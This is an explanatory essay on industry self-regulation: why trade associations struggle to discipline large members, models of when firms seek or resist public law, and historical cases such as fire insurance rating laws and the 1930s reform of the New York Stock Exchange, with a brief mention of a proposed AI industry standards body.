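# Industry self-regulation and the pressure to replace private standards with law

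## How industries write and enforce their own standards

In industry self-regulation, firms in the same trade agree on rules for their own conduct and, in some trades, check that everyone follows them. Trade associations and professional bodies do this for products and activities such as toys, advertising, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Many of these bodies have little power over a large member that refuses to comply. Suppose an association of fifty manufacturers adopts a safety code, and its largest member, which pays a fifth of the budget and makes a third of the industry's output, decides not to follow it. The association can write to the firm or expel it, but expulsion would not stop the firm from selling its products and would leave the association to replace a fifth of its budget. Governments sometimes respond to such failures by passing a law, which a firm in that position may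 have reason to ask for or to resist.

### What a standard-setting body does

A private standard is a rule of conduct written by firms or their association rather than by a legislature or public agency. A standard-setting body is the organisation that writes the standard, and it may also check that members follow it. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes in consumer markets, divides the work into developing the rules, monitoring compliance with them and enforcing them.

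Many industry bodies write standards but do not enforce them. The American National Standards Institute and similar groups publish tens of thousands of voluntary technical standards and leave their use to manufacturers and buyers. By contrast, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's complaints body, has investigated complaints from consumers and rival advertisers since 1971. It publishes its decisions, and advertisers can appeal to a board that includes people from outside the industry. Pitofsky (1998), in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the division had handled more than 3,500 cases. In a clear majority of them, the advertiser changed or dropped the advertisement, although it was not obliged to.

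An internal constraint is anything within the body that can make a member comply. The mildest is an audit, in which the body or an inspector it hires checks what the member does. Andrew King, a management scholar who studied the chemical industry's programme, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful schemes often give this job to third parties. An audit has little force by itself, so bodies attach consequences to it. They can publish the names of members who fail, or fine them if members accepted fines when they joined. Where the firms buy cover from a common insurer, the insurer can charge a badly run member more or refuse to cover it. The body can also expel the member. The harshest measure, and the one most likely to end in court, is for the other members to refuse to deal with it.

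Competition law limits how an industry can punish firms that break its standards. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled illegal a boycott by a guild of dress designers, whose members had agreed to shun any shop that stocked copies of their designs. The Court called the guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals and punishments. Pitofsky thought later courts would read that language more narrowly, and he saw little antitrust risk in publishing the names of firms that fall short, since informed customers then impose the penalty themselves. Expelling a member carries a risk somewhere between the two. When a buying cooperative expelled a stationer, the Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative held market power or controlled something a stationer needed in order to compete. The rule is sensible but awkward for self-regulators,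 because courts are most likely to examine the expulsions that would seriously hurt a firm.

Some self-regulatory bodies rely on outside pressure to enforce their standards. When an advertiser refuses to accept a decision, the National Advertising Division often refers the matter to the FTC, which runs its own investigation and can take enforcement action. King likewise found that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. A body that depends on such pressure can enforce its standards only as far as outsiders are willing to act.

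In practice, associations rarely punish their members. *The Internal Challenges of Associational Governance* (Dadush, 2017) describes persuasion as the usual response to a breach and expulsion as a rare last resort. Its example is the biotechnology association BIO, which expelled Turing Pharmaceuticals in 2015 after Turing multiplied the price of the drug Daraprim overnight. BIO also returned the company's membership dues.

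### Why the largest members are hardest to discipline

A member's exit cost, meaning what it would lose by leaving the body, limits any penalty the body can impose. A firm that would lose $2 million by leaving will leave rather than pay a $5 million fine. For most trade associations, this limit is low. Dadush points out that membership is voluntary and non-exclusive, so a firm can belong to several associations at once, shift its attention among them, or found a new one. A firm that leaves may even keep some of the benefits of membership as a free rider, a firm that shares the benefit of a standard (such as a better public image for the trade or a regulator who stays away) without bearing its cost.

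All this applies to members of every size, but large members have further advantages, the most obvious being money. Associations depend on dues, and Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) found in *Who Governs the Business Association?* that 87% of about a thousand US associations charge some members more than others. On average the top rate is 37 times the bottom one, but a few extreme cases produce that figure, and the median ratio is only 3.8. In the median association, the top rate is also just a third higher than the next one down. The idea that a single firm controls an association's funding therefore fits some associations well and many others badly. It fits better as budgets grow, since richer associations tend to have a wider spread between top and bottom rates. It is probably more common for a few big firms to be able to cut off much of the secretariat's funding if they act together.

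Large firms also fill the associations' boards. Egerod and his co-authors matched association directors to listed companies and found that firms with a seat had more than eight times the assets of other firms in their industry. But most of the associations whose voting rules they examined did not favor large firms. The researchers obtained governing documents for 112 associations, which they do not treat as a representative sample. In nearly three quarters of them, ordinary members had equal votes, so on paper any two small members could outvote the largest. About 10% weighted votes by size or contribution, and another 6% gave no vote to members outside the board.

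Equal votes give small members limited protection, because interests with more money can send more people to vote. Pitofsky describes a dispute over a private electrical code that many local governments had written into their own safety rules. The code required steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, in high-rise buildings. When a newcomer proposed allowing plastic, the steel producers sent 230 people to the association's annual meeting solely to vote against it. Each person had only one vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

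Powerful members can use expulsion for their own ends. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a Washington lobby for large financial firms, restricted membership to banks with at least $25 billion in assets and to two payment networks. Egerod and colleagues recount that 37 firms lost their places, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was about to become the Roundtable's chairman. The expulsions concerned lobbying strategy, not a breach of standards, but they show that an association can expel important members when its most powerful members want it to.

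The OECD counts industry's technical knowledge among the main advantages of self-regulation, but the same document warns that a few firms with the resources to organise and run a scheme may shape it to serve their own interests. The two points are connected because a small secretariat has to borrow engineers or lawyers to draft a detailed rule, and it may need the same people to judge whether someone has broken it. In a concentrated industry, many of them will work for the largest members. This seems to be how committees operate, but the influence that comes from expertise is harder to measure than dues or board seats, and nobody has produced comparable figures for it.

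Members of a voluntary body can also leave it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks set up in 2021 under United Nations auspices, required members to set targets for cutting the emissions they finance. The six largest US banks had left by the end of January 2025, and five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks. In April the more than 120 remaining members voted to soften the rules. According to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*, the guidance had said that banks "shall" set targets, and the new text only recommended that they do. The alliance's chair hoped the change would attract more banks. In August, UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance initiative behind the alliance, announced that the steering group had asked members to vote on ending the membership structure and keeping only the guidance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in October that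 the alliance had closed immediately after the vote.

The banks' unwillingness to follow strict rules only partly explains why they left the alliance. Some US lawmakers were alleging that membership broke antitrust law, and climate groups thought the banks feared the incoming Trump administration. The case shows that the alliance had little power to keep its members once that pressure came, because banks didn't need its permission to go on lending and lost no customers by leaving.

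A few bodies are in a much stronger position. Dadush calls them leader-associations, bodies that an industry recognises as its rulemaker. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) wrote the standard contracts that govern nearly every swap, a type of financial contract, and a company that refuses to use them trades at a disadvantage. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found that expulsion from the leading association in the diamond or cotton trade could shut a dealer out of the business entirely. Leaving these associations is hard because they control something every trader needs.

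Dadush adds that people who meet year after year on committees, and at association golf tournaments and galas, develop a loyalty to the group that makes them keep its rules even when nobody would punish a breach. There is good evidence for this among traders who deal with each other repeatedly. It is less clear how far such loyalty would restrain a very large company with a lot of money at stake, and Dadush expects cooperation to become harder as the gap in resources between members widens.

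### Three ways for law to take over

When a legislature does act on a private standard, the result usually takes one of three forms.

Statutory backing is a law that keeps the private body but makes its rules binding, usually under a public supervisor. US securities trading is the standard example. Stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), are self-regulatory organisations (SROs), which are industry-run bodies that write and enforce rules for their members, in some sectors under a public agency's supervision. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, such a body must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and file every proposed change to its rules. Most substantive changes need the Commission's approval. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules can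 take effect on filing, though the Commission then has 60 days to suspend them.

Statutory replacement is a law that takes the making or enforcing of a standard away from the industry, as happened in US telemarketing. From 1985 the Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls, but using the list was voluntary. By 1998 the association was proposing to make its use compulsory for members, and Pitofsky reported that FTC staff saw no antitrust objection. The larger problem was that the association had no power over callers who had never joined. The government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and introduced a binding rule with civil penalties.

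Codification turns an existing private practice into a legal duty. In 1976, the US Toy Industry Association developed a toy safety standard that later became the formal industry standard ASTM F963. Congress endorsed it, and according to the OECD it became a mandatory federal rule in 2012.

The borders between the three are not sharp. A committee of the private standards organisation ASTM International, with members from industry, consumer groups and government, still revises the toy standard, so the arrangement has some features of statutory backing. The OECD also cites a finer scale by the policy researchers Ian Bartle and Peter Vass, which runs from schemes empowered by statute to those with only tacit state support. The coarser division makes it easier to follow who gained or lost control of a standard. It leaves open a fourth possibility, in which legislators never pass a law or pass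 one that leaves the private body alone.

### The choice of cases

Of the nine cases that bear on the question, six come from older industries (stockbroking, electricity transmission, chemicals, auditing, nuclear power and the manufacture of synthetic DNA) and three concern the companies that train the most capable AI models. The last of these three is still unfolding. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) names the US brokers' regulator as the model for it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intend to launch it without government oversight.

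The cases differ in three ways. First, the party that escaped the private rules may be a leading member, a firm that never joined, or nearly the whole trade. Second, the request for a law may come from the standard-setting body, some of its members, or politicians after a disaster. Third, the outcomes vary. For instance, a public board replaced auditors' system of reviewing one another, while nuclear operators kept their private regulator.

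Public law was at least a serious prospect in all nine cases, so they are not a random sample. They exclude industries whose private rules worked quietly for decades and those whose rules collapsed without a law replacing them, as the bankers' climate rules did. The cases can therefore help show what powerful members did when law was a serious prospect, but not how often law replaces a weak standard-setting body.

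## Why a powerful member might seek public law, or resist it

A firm that can break its industry's rules while its competitors keep them has little reason to want those rules made law, but it might badly want a law if everyone breaks them. An invented example with two large firms shows how a weak standard-setting body can produce either attitude.

### Two firms and a safety standard

Suppose firms A and B make up most of an industry and have agreed on a safety standard that costs each firm $4 million a year to keep. If both keep it, the public comes to trust the industry and each firm gains $6 million, for a net gain of $2 million. If only one keeps it, accidents at the other firm stop that trust from forming. The firm that complied spends $4 million and loses $3 million in sales to its cheaper competitor, for a net loss of $7 million, while the competitor gains $3 million. If neither keeps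 it, neither gains or loses anything.

| | B keeps the standard | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the standard** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −7, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −7 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B complies, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B defects, A gets 0 instead of −7. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both complied.

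If the industry association charges a defector a penalty of 1, defecting against a firm that complies brings 2, the same as complying. Joint compliance then becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its conduct alone. A slightly larger penalty would make complying strictly better. But a penalty of 1 would not restore compliance once it has collapsed. Each firm would accept the penalty and keep defecting, because returning to the standard alone would leave it at −7. The association would need a penalty of at least 7 to bring firms back one at a time.

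If A's exit cost is only 0.5, however, A will resign rather than accept even the penalty of 1, and will get 2.5 from defecting. Joint compliance then breaks down, even though only a small penalty was needed to sustain it.

Unlike a private standard, a law does not let firms resign. Suppose a law forces both firms to keep the standard but lowers each one's payoff by k compared with the private version, through paperwork, inspections and lost freedom to choose their own methods. Each firm then gets 2 − k. If both firms are currently defecting, each gets 0 and wants the law if k is below 2. If only one is defecting, it gets 3 and opposes the law even if k is zero. Its compliant competitor gets −7 and would accept the law for any k below 9.

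A firm will comply at such a loss only if it faces a constraint that its competitor does not. Suppose B's customers insist on membership of the association, so leaving would cost B 10, while A has a famous brand and would lose only 0.5. If the association sets its penalty at 8, B accepts −7 to avoid the penalty, and A resigns. The most likely opponent of a law is therefore a powerful firm with a low exit cost in an industry whose other members have high ones. If B's customers stopped caring about membership, B would defect too, and A would lose the sales it had been taking from B. A law with a low k should then start to look attractive to A.

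In the example, k is the same for both firms, and neither can influence whether the law passes. Real firms would face different costs under a law, and they lobby for or against it.

### Mutual restraint and the fire insurers

Economists have mostly studied mutual defection in agreements about prices. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit and use it to limit competition, a view now known as capture theory. *Regulating American Industries* (Schneiberg and Bartley, 2001) explains how the theory applies to cartels. Firms try to hold prices up by private agreement, members cheat, and the others turn to the state because a law binds everyone. Industries should want regulation most when they have many firms, which makes cheating harder to detect, and when those firms differ in size and strategy, which makes agreement harder to reach. Industries should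 want it least where the public is hostile to them, since a government that can enforce prices can also lower those prices.

Firms face the same problem with a safety standard as with a price agreement, even though a price agreement takes money from customers and a safety standard may protect them. Each firm would like the others to be bound and fears being the only one bound.

Fire insurance was a good test case for Schneiberg and Bartley because American insurers spent decades trying to fix prices privately. The insurers had a stronger justification than most cartels, since price wars pushed premiums below the cost of claims and a fire that burned a city could cost more than the industry could pay. Between 1865 and 1920 they set up more than 1,000 price compacts, rating bodies and data-pooling boards, but these kept failing. A member of the National Board of Fire Underwriters complained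 that companies solemnly agreed on rates at meetings and then sent their agents "secret instructions" to disregard them.

From 1909 to 1944, 34 states passed laws that allowed insurers to set rates together under a state commissioner's oversight. Sixteen gave the commissioner broad powers, including the power to order changes in the general level of rates. The other 18 passed weaker laws that let the commissioner act only against rates that discriminated unfairly between properties.

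Schneiberg and Bartley followed 48 states from 1906 to 1930 and estimated, for each legislative session, what made a state without such a law more likely to pass one. When they looked at market conditions alone, capture theory explained adoption moderately well. Laws were more likely where insurance agents were more numerous and where the market was more evenly divided among types of company, such as policyholder-owned mutuals and shareholder-owned firms. But once the analysis included politics and public controversy, no market condition remained statistically significant. States with a larger share of small manufacturers, who were less able than big customers to obtain rebates, were more likely to regulate. In a model that combined market conditions with measures of controversy and state capacity, the odds of adopting a law were 4.5 times as high where the legislature had investigated insurers'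 rates and about 3.2 times as high where the state had outlawed rate compacts.

The evidence fits capture theory better for the weaker laws than for the strong ones. In the fullest version of the analysis, a mix of company types made a weak law more likely but had no clear effect on strong laws, which depended on farmers, small businesses and endorsement by courts and regulators. New York, where the leading insurers were based, was the first state to pass a weak law, after company officials had repeatedly warned legislators about the stronger laws in Kansas and Texas. The companies also defeated a bill for full rate control in 1911, and the state passed one only after they dropped their opposition in 1921.

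The statistics cover only 33 laws, and the link between company types and weak laws meets only a loose test of significance. They also show the conditions under which laws passed rather than who asked for them. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that firms unable to sustain a private agreement could simply get a law from the legislature on request. Insurers mostly got regulation where outsiders were strong enough to threaten them with something worse, and they then worked to keep it mild. In the example, this means that firms asking for a law do not get to choose k.

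### Legal cover for private agreements

The insurers also needed the laws to make their cooperation legal. Between 1885 and 1910, 24 states banned rate compacts, and a rating law permitted the same kind of agreement. A Supreme Court decision threatened this arrangement in 1944, but Congress protected it the next year, and by 1948 every state had a rating law. The Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers, had no such statute to protect its boycott, which the Court struck down in 1941.

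Other industries have used the same protection. *Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) describes how the US government let trade associations write codes of conduct in the 1930s and exempted the codes from antitrust law. Farm legislation of that decade also allowed marketing orders, under which boards of growers and handlers could limit the amount of fruit or vegetables each producer sold. Only 17 of these orders came into force in the 1930s. By 1981 there were 48, covering more than half the fruit and vegetables grown in the country, although the economic emergency that had justified them was long over. Grajzl and Murrell treat the later orders as a case of political capture at consumers' expense.

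A body that sets safety standards most needs legal protection when it wants to punish someone, because a statute can authorise expulsions and boycotts that a court might otherwise strike down. Members that already comply should welcome such a statute, but a large member that expects to be punished has strong reason to prefer an association deterred by the risk of being sued.

### Promises that customers can believe

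A firm may also want a law because customers do not believe its claims about its products. If customers cannot judge safety for themselves, a careless firm can make the same claims as a careful one and charge the same price until something goes wrong. Reputation keeps firms honest only if cheating is discovered quickly, or if the higher prices an honest firm can charge over the years are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. If neither is true, a careful firm might accept state inspection, because a legal duty makes its promise more believable.

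Grajzl and Murrell cite a 1995 model by Thomas Gehrig and Peter Jost in which regulation helps producers commit to high quality in this way. The model also contains an argument against public law, because self-regulation can serve the public better than a government inspector if only producers know enough to assess quality. The wish for credibility should therefore lead producers to seek a law mainly in trades where an outsider could learn to tell good work from bad.

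The largest members may not be the ones that most need public law. A well-known brand already reassures customers, and a law that certifies every firm gives small competitors some of the same advantage. But a large firm has more sales to lose when a scandal at a small competitor scares customers away from the whole trade.

A firm's request for a stricter rule on its own products is also poor evidence of its motives. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, formally models when firms will seek such rules and finds that they can obtain them by being strategic about the scientific information they provide. The regulator may act on sound science and still give a company the commercial outcome it wanted.

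### Rules that cost competitors more

A company may support a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) uses this idea to explain why some American companies lobbied for a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions and make firms trade permits for them. The aluminium producer Alcoa was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, even though smelting takes a great deal of energy and imports were a serious threat. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda ran a single smelter in Missouri on electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

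Kennard's model has two firms that sell the same product, and regulation adds a different amount to each one's cost per unit. The cleaner firm, which has the smaller added cost, gains from regulation only if that cost is less than half its competitor's. In an invented example, the market price is 12 minus the total number of units sold, and neither firm has any other costs. Without regulation, each firm sells 4 units and earns 16. A rule that adds 1 to the cleaner firm's unit cost and 4 to its competitor's raises the cleaner firm's profit to about 21.8 and cuts the other's to about 2.8. If the added costs are 1 and 1.5, the cleaner firm gains market share, but its profit falls to about 14.7.

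Firms sometimes discover such an advantage only after a law has passed. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule burdened its main competitors much more, because their gas plants were older and less efficient. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

Beyond these cases, Kennard finds that companies were significantly more likely to lobby for the 2009 bill if their competitors faced high costs under it. Kennard estimates those costs indirectly from geography, since coal supplies much more of the electricity in some states than in others. Share price changes after the House of Representatives passed the bill are consistent with this finding. Manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of firms gained. The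 bill later stalled in the Senate.

The theory explains timing less well. A company's plants and power contracts change slowly, but corporate support for climate law has sometimes grown within a few years. Some companies may have concluded that a law was coming and preferred to help write it. The House bill closely followed draft legislation from a business group that Alcoa had helped found, which fits either explanation.

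A cost advantage of this kind is worth little under a private standard that competitors can ignore. The association's weakness therefore gives the firm with the advantage a reason to seek a law. If the most powerful member owns the old plants, by the same reasoning it will oppose the law.

### One rule in place of many

A company that sells in every US state must follow every state's laws. If ten states each pass a rule that costs it 0.5, it pays 5 in total. It would be better off under a single federal rule that cost 3, provided the federal law preempted, or displaced, the state rules. The company might have preferred no rule, but that is no longer an option once states begin to legislate. A competitor that sells in only one state pays 0.5 under state law and would lose from the change, so the argument applies mostly to large firms.

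Private bodies can find it hard to achieve uniformity by themselves. In 2004, thirteen large food retailers tried to replace three regional safety standards for their suppliers with a single one, but the old standards survived, leaving suppliers with four.

The evidence that companies seek law to get uniform rules is weaker than the logic suggests. Kennard notes a common view that multinationals support climate regulation to make national policies compatible, but offers a different explanation. A manufacturer that buys its parts abroad can gain when domestic regulation raises the price of parts at home, because competitors who buy at home then pay more. Such a firm would lose this advantage if the countries' rules became the same. When a company calls for a single rule, its position is easier to interpret if it says which existing laws the new one should replace, and whether it would still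 want the new law if they stayed in force.

### Adopting a standard to keep the law away

Firms can also use a private standard to prevent a law, which is known as forestalling. Grajzl and Murrell summarise a model by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) in which an industry cuts pollution voluntarily so that environmental campaigners will not press for stricter legislation. For example, if a campaign would cost an environmental group 10 and the law it wants is worth 15 to it, the group will campaign. If the industry first adopts a voluntary measure worth 6 to the group, the law would add only 9, so the group will not campaign. The industry avoids the law by giving up much less than the law would have demanded. Maxwell and his co-authors point out that everyone may be better off, since nobody has spent money on a political fight.

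Activists can respond to this strategy. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a group of activists and a public regulator. With a regulator present, the firm regulates itself to head off public rules, and the activists start and continue boycotts to make public rules more likely. Without one, the activists boycott to get the firm to regulate itself. A voluntary standard can thus be a victory for activists in a country without a regulator but a setback in a country that has one.

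Experiments suggest that forestalling works. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voluntary environmental programmes affected support for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that the research covered six environmental issues. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. Including officials is useful because a change of mind among voters might never reach the people who write the rules. The experiments cannot show how long the effect would last once a bill was before a legislature and both sides were campaigning.

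The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A weak association cannot guarantee full membership, and its largest member knows that its own absence would be very noticeable. A powerful firm that dislikes regulation may therefore follow a private standard even though nobody could force it to.

The two-firm example can include this threat. Suppose a law with k equal to 3 would leave each firm at −1, and legislators might pass it if they see a firm defecting. If they would do so with probability q, a firm that defects while the other complies can expect 3 − 4q. Once q reaches one quarter, that is no more than the 2 it gets by complying. A one-in-four chance of the law can therefore replace the penalty that the association could not impose, and a firm cannot escape the law by resigning. The threat stops working if legislators seem certain to act whatever the industry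 does, because complying then does nothing to prevent the law.

### When firms abandon their own standards

Writing a private standard takes up executives' time, so firms are likely to stop when the work no longer seems likely to be worth the effort. Firms that wanted to forestall a law lose interest once a strict law looks certain, but firms that feared political deadlock, or a law too weak to solve their problem, have reason to carry on until they believe the public rule will be acceptable. A nearly finished standard is also harder to abandon than a new one because less work remains.

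A government can end work on a private standard without imposing any duty, as happened when US guidelines on screening orders for synthetic DNA were less strict than what companies had already agreed to do. Legislators and firms, who can argue for years about whether a safety measure is affordable, then lose the chance to learn much of the answer from a private standard in operation. That is a reason to let private and public rule-making run side by side for a while, even if a law is the eventual aim.

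Some powerful firms have less need of an association or a law because they can impose a standard on their suppliers. After news reports in the 1980s about dolphins dying in tuna nets, the canner StarKist announced that it would buy only tuna caught by dolphin-safe methods. Its two main competitors almost immediately did the same. Together the three companies sold 84% of the canned tuna in the United States, and few fishing fleets could afford to lose them. Buyers do not have to be unanimous. Once those that want the standard control enough of the market, the rest cannot buy enough to keep even one non-compliant supplier in business. Suppliers therefore have high exit costs, and the big buyers can enforce the standard without giving a legislature any say in it.

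### What governments want from a private standard

A firm that wants a law still needs a government willing to pass one, and the government may prefer to let the industry write the detailed rules. Grajzl and Murrell model that decision as a trade-off between the industry's expertise, which makes rules cheaper to adjust, and its self-interest. In the model the government delegates rule-writing to the industry when

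σ² / (p − c)² > ¼ × [(4 + 3γ_R + γ_SR) / (γ_R − γ_SR)] × α²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the effects of the law are, and p and c are the rules that producers and consumers each prefer. γ_R and γ_SR are the costs of adjusting rules under government regulation and self-regulation, and α is the weight that the government gives to consumers, from 0 to 1. If γ_R is 2 and γ_SR is 1, the right-hand side is 2.75α². A government that cares only about producers (α = 0) always delegates. One that weighs both sides equally (α = 0.5) delegates when the left-hand side is above about 0.69, and one that cares only about consumers (α = 1) delegates when it is above 2.75. Delegation is therefore most likely when the effects of the law are very uncertain and producers and consumers want similar rules.

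Grajzl and Murrell use the model to explain why the United States relied on government agencies in the early twentieth century and on industry bodies in the 1930s, when the economy was in crisis and there was wide agreement that cooperation was needed. They chose the model's values for each period with hindsight, so this illustrates the model more than it tests it. They also compared how 77 countries regulated alcohol advertising. As the model implies, countries with English-style common law, where judges have more discretion and a statute's effects are harder to predict, made more use of self-regulation. This comparison gives the model some support, though it covers only a narrow field.

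Governments also have to decide what to do about private standards that already exist. Renckens, in *Private Governance and Public Authority*, examines four sets of private sustainability schemes in the European Union. The EU took over the definition of organic farming in 1991, and in 2009 it set criteria for sustainable biofuels. It decided against regulating fair trade labels in 1999 and again in 2009, and a proposal on fisheries labels from around 2008 never became law. Renckens argues that the outcomes differed because the EU is more likely to step in when an official standard would help European producers set their goods apart, and when competing private schemes have confused buyers or distorted trade.

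Lobbying by the private schemes plays a part in Renckens's account, but it does not guarantee a result. The EU declined to make rules on fair trade despite repeated calls from private organisations and policymakers. The biofuels schemes became part of a public system, because producers can show that they meet the EU's criteria by using a scheme the EU has approved. In return, the schemes had to submit their procedures to official scrutiny, and they adopted the EU's standard almost word for word.

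## Brokers and stock exchanges in the 1930s

In the 1930s, two groups in the American securities business turned to the federal government because their private rules did not bind some of the people who most needed them. Brokers at the New York Stock Exchange could not control the faction that ran it. Investment bankers, who sell new issues of stocks and bonds, had a binding code of conduct for about eighteen months before a Supreme Court ruling ended it. FINRA, which regulates brokers today, grew out of the bankers' response to that ruling.

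### The Old Guard at the Exchange

Commission brokers on the Exchange traded for the public and badly needed new customers after the 1929 crash. Floor traders, who bought and sold for themselves, and specialists, who handled the trading in particular stocks, could get by on business with other members. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, floor traders and specialists owned half the seats on the Exchange in the mid-1930s but held two-thirds of the places on its board of governors.

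Richard Whitney led the board's dominant clique, which Wall Street called the Old Guard, and he kept control of it after he lost the presidency of the Exchange in 1935. Time magazine wrote in 1938 that his method was to have the Exchange agree to whatever reform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggested and then evade it on a technicality.

His main opponents inside the Exchange were Paul Shields, E. A. Pierce and John Hanes, whose firms took orders from customers all over the country. They had opposed Whitney in 1934, when he fought the law that created the SEC, and had helped force him out of the presidency. Their firms stood to gain from any reform that persuaded ordinary investors to trade again. The Old Guard needed those investors less and would lose control of the board.

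The 1934 law left exchanges to govern themselves but gave the SEC reserve powers. The SEC could ask an exchange to change its rules on matters such as members' financial soundness, and could impose the change if the exchange failed to act. William O. Douglas, who became SEC chairman in September 1937, was willing to use these powers and told the Exchange to reform itself or let the SEC take over. Shields and Pierce soon called on him in Washington and proposed a reorganisation.

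The Exchange's negotiators went through 15 drafts of a letter promising change before Douglas broke off the talks in November. He then publicly attacked the Exchange as a private club and demanded that it rid itself of any element of the casino. Time reported that members on the trading floor responded by shouting "Casino!" whenever they had trouble getting the price they wanted.

The Old Guard hoped that a committee would delay reform. But Charles Gay, the Exchange's president, filled it with reformers and chose an outsider, the industrialist Carle Conway, to lead it. On January 27, 1938, the committee recommended a paid president, a larger professional staff and more democratic governance. A few days earlier the SEC had sharply restricted short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall), which showed members what direct regulation could be like. The Exchange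 endorsed the plan at once, while Whitney organised opposition to it.

### How Whitney escaped notice

Whitney had been stealing from his customers, and he had also taken cash and securities from the Gratuity Fund, which the Exchange kept for the families of dead members. In a draft report of September 1938, the SEC (1938) concluded that his malpractices had gone on unhindered for almost twelve years. The Exchange's auditors did not normally check that securities left with a broker for safekeeping were still there. The Exchange required financial statements from firms that dealt with the public, but Whitney's firm served brokers and banks and did not have to file them.

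In late 1937 the Exchange extended the requirement to file statements to firms like Richard Whitney's, apparently to get ahead of the SEC, according to Time's *Ex-Knight*. Whitney's first statement was due on February 15, 1938. He was nearly insolvent and asked for more time. The request made the Exchange curious, so it sent an accountant to his offices as soon as the statement arrived. The Exchange expelled him in March, and he went to Sing Sing prison.

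Two partners in the bank J. P. Morgan & Co. had known about Richard Whitney's misconduct for months. In November 1937 one of them, his brother George, borrowed $1,082,000 from the other, Thomas Lamont, so that Richard could repay the Gratuity Fund. Neither told the Exchange's authorities about the misconduct. Time's *Code of Silence* quotes the SEC's final report, which blamed an "unwritten code of silence" about the misdeeds of members like Whitney. The bank replied that it had concealed nothing, since a vice president of the Exchange had himself demanded the fund's property back and received it. If that is true, the Exchange's failure was worse than the SEC's charge implied, because one of its officers had good reason to investigate months before anyone did.

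The reforms began before the Whitney scandal. Douglas maintained that he had already won, and the Exchange had endorsed the Conway plan more than a month before Whitney's exposure. But resistance collapsed after the scandal. Within hours of expelling Whitney, the Exchange passed a new constitution, and its new board included no members of the Old Guard. The commission brokers had beaten the faction that outvoted them. They didn't need a new statute because the SEC already had enough power to make a threat believable.

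Even under its new management, the Exchange was reluctant to punish prominent people. In December 1938 it decided not to act against other members involved in the Whitney affair. The SEC responded in a draft statement that self-regulation would not be in proper balance until the rules applied to "the little fellow and the big shot alike."

Customers' money was also still at risk. The SEC's September draft showed that 259 member firms held $196 million of customers' uninvested cash at the end of May 1938 but had only $168 million in the bank. That autumn Douglas made another threat, this time to separate the business of brokers, who trade for customers, from that of dealers, who trade for themselves. In return he got better audits and new capital requirements.

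### The investment bankers lose their code

Securities that did not trade on an exchange were traded over the counter, in deals that firms made directly with customers or with each other. The main trade body in this market was the Investment Bankers Association, founded in 1912. It had no power to enforce its standards, and SEC Historical Society researchers note that many members preferred this.

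Its leaders also feared antitrust law. *Self-Regulation and the Maloney Bill* (1938), an industry memorandum, calls this the main obstacle to effective self-regulation before 1933. The National Industrial Recovery Act removed that obstacle in 1933 by exempting industry codes from antitrust law, and it gave the codes legal force. The bankers wrote their code late that year, and a new federal agency, the National Recovery Administration, supervised it.

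The memorandum ranks the bankers' code among the best that any industry produced, as one might expect from people who had helped run it. Better evidence that they valued the code is that, while it was still in force, its committee opened talks about moving supervision to the SEC, a permanent regulator with expertise in their business.

In May 1935, before those talks had produced anything, the Supreme Court struck down the Act in a case about the Schechter brothers' poultry business in Brooklyn. The bankers asked their lawyers whether they could keep the code in force by private contract. The lawyers thought such an agreement would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but only after long and expensive litigation, and they advised firms not to sign one.

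The SEC's leaders urged the bankers to keep the organisation together in the hope that a law would follow. In July 1935 the code committee polled every registered investment banker, and more than 90% of those who replied voted to keep the organisation going and help pay for it, though firms that disliked the code may not have answered.

A committee of bankers then drew up a permanent plan. SEC chairman James Landis had told them to ignore existing law and political difficulties, so the plan shows fairly well what they wanted. Members of the new association would admit only other members to syndicates, the groups of firms that sell a new issue together, and would give dealer discounts only to members. Any dealer who stayed out would lose business. The bankers were willing to let members appeal against punishments to the SEC or the courts.

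The plan needed a statute to protect it from antitrust suits, and the bankers and the SEC agreed that Congress would not pass one. They removed the plan's restrictions on dealing and invited firms to join the resulting organization, the Investment Bankers Conference. It soon had 1,671 members but no power to discipline them, and a firm that resigned lost almost nothing.

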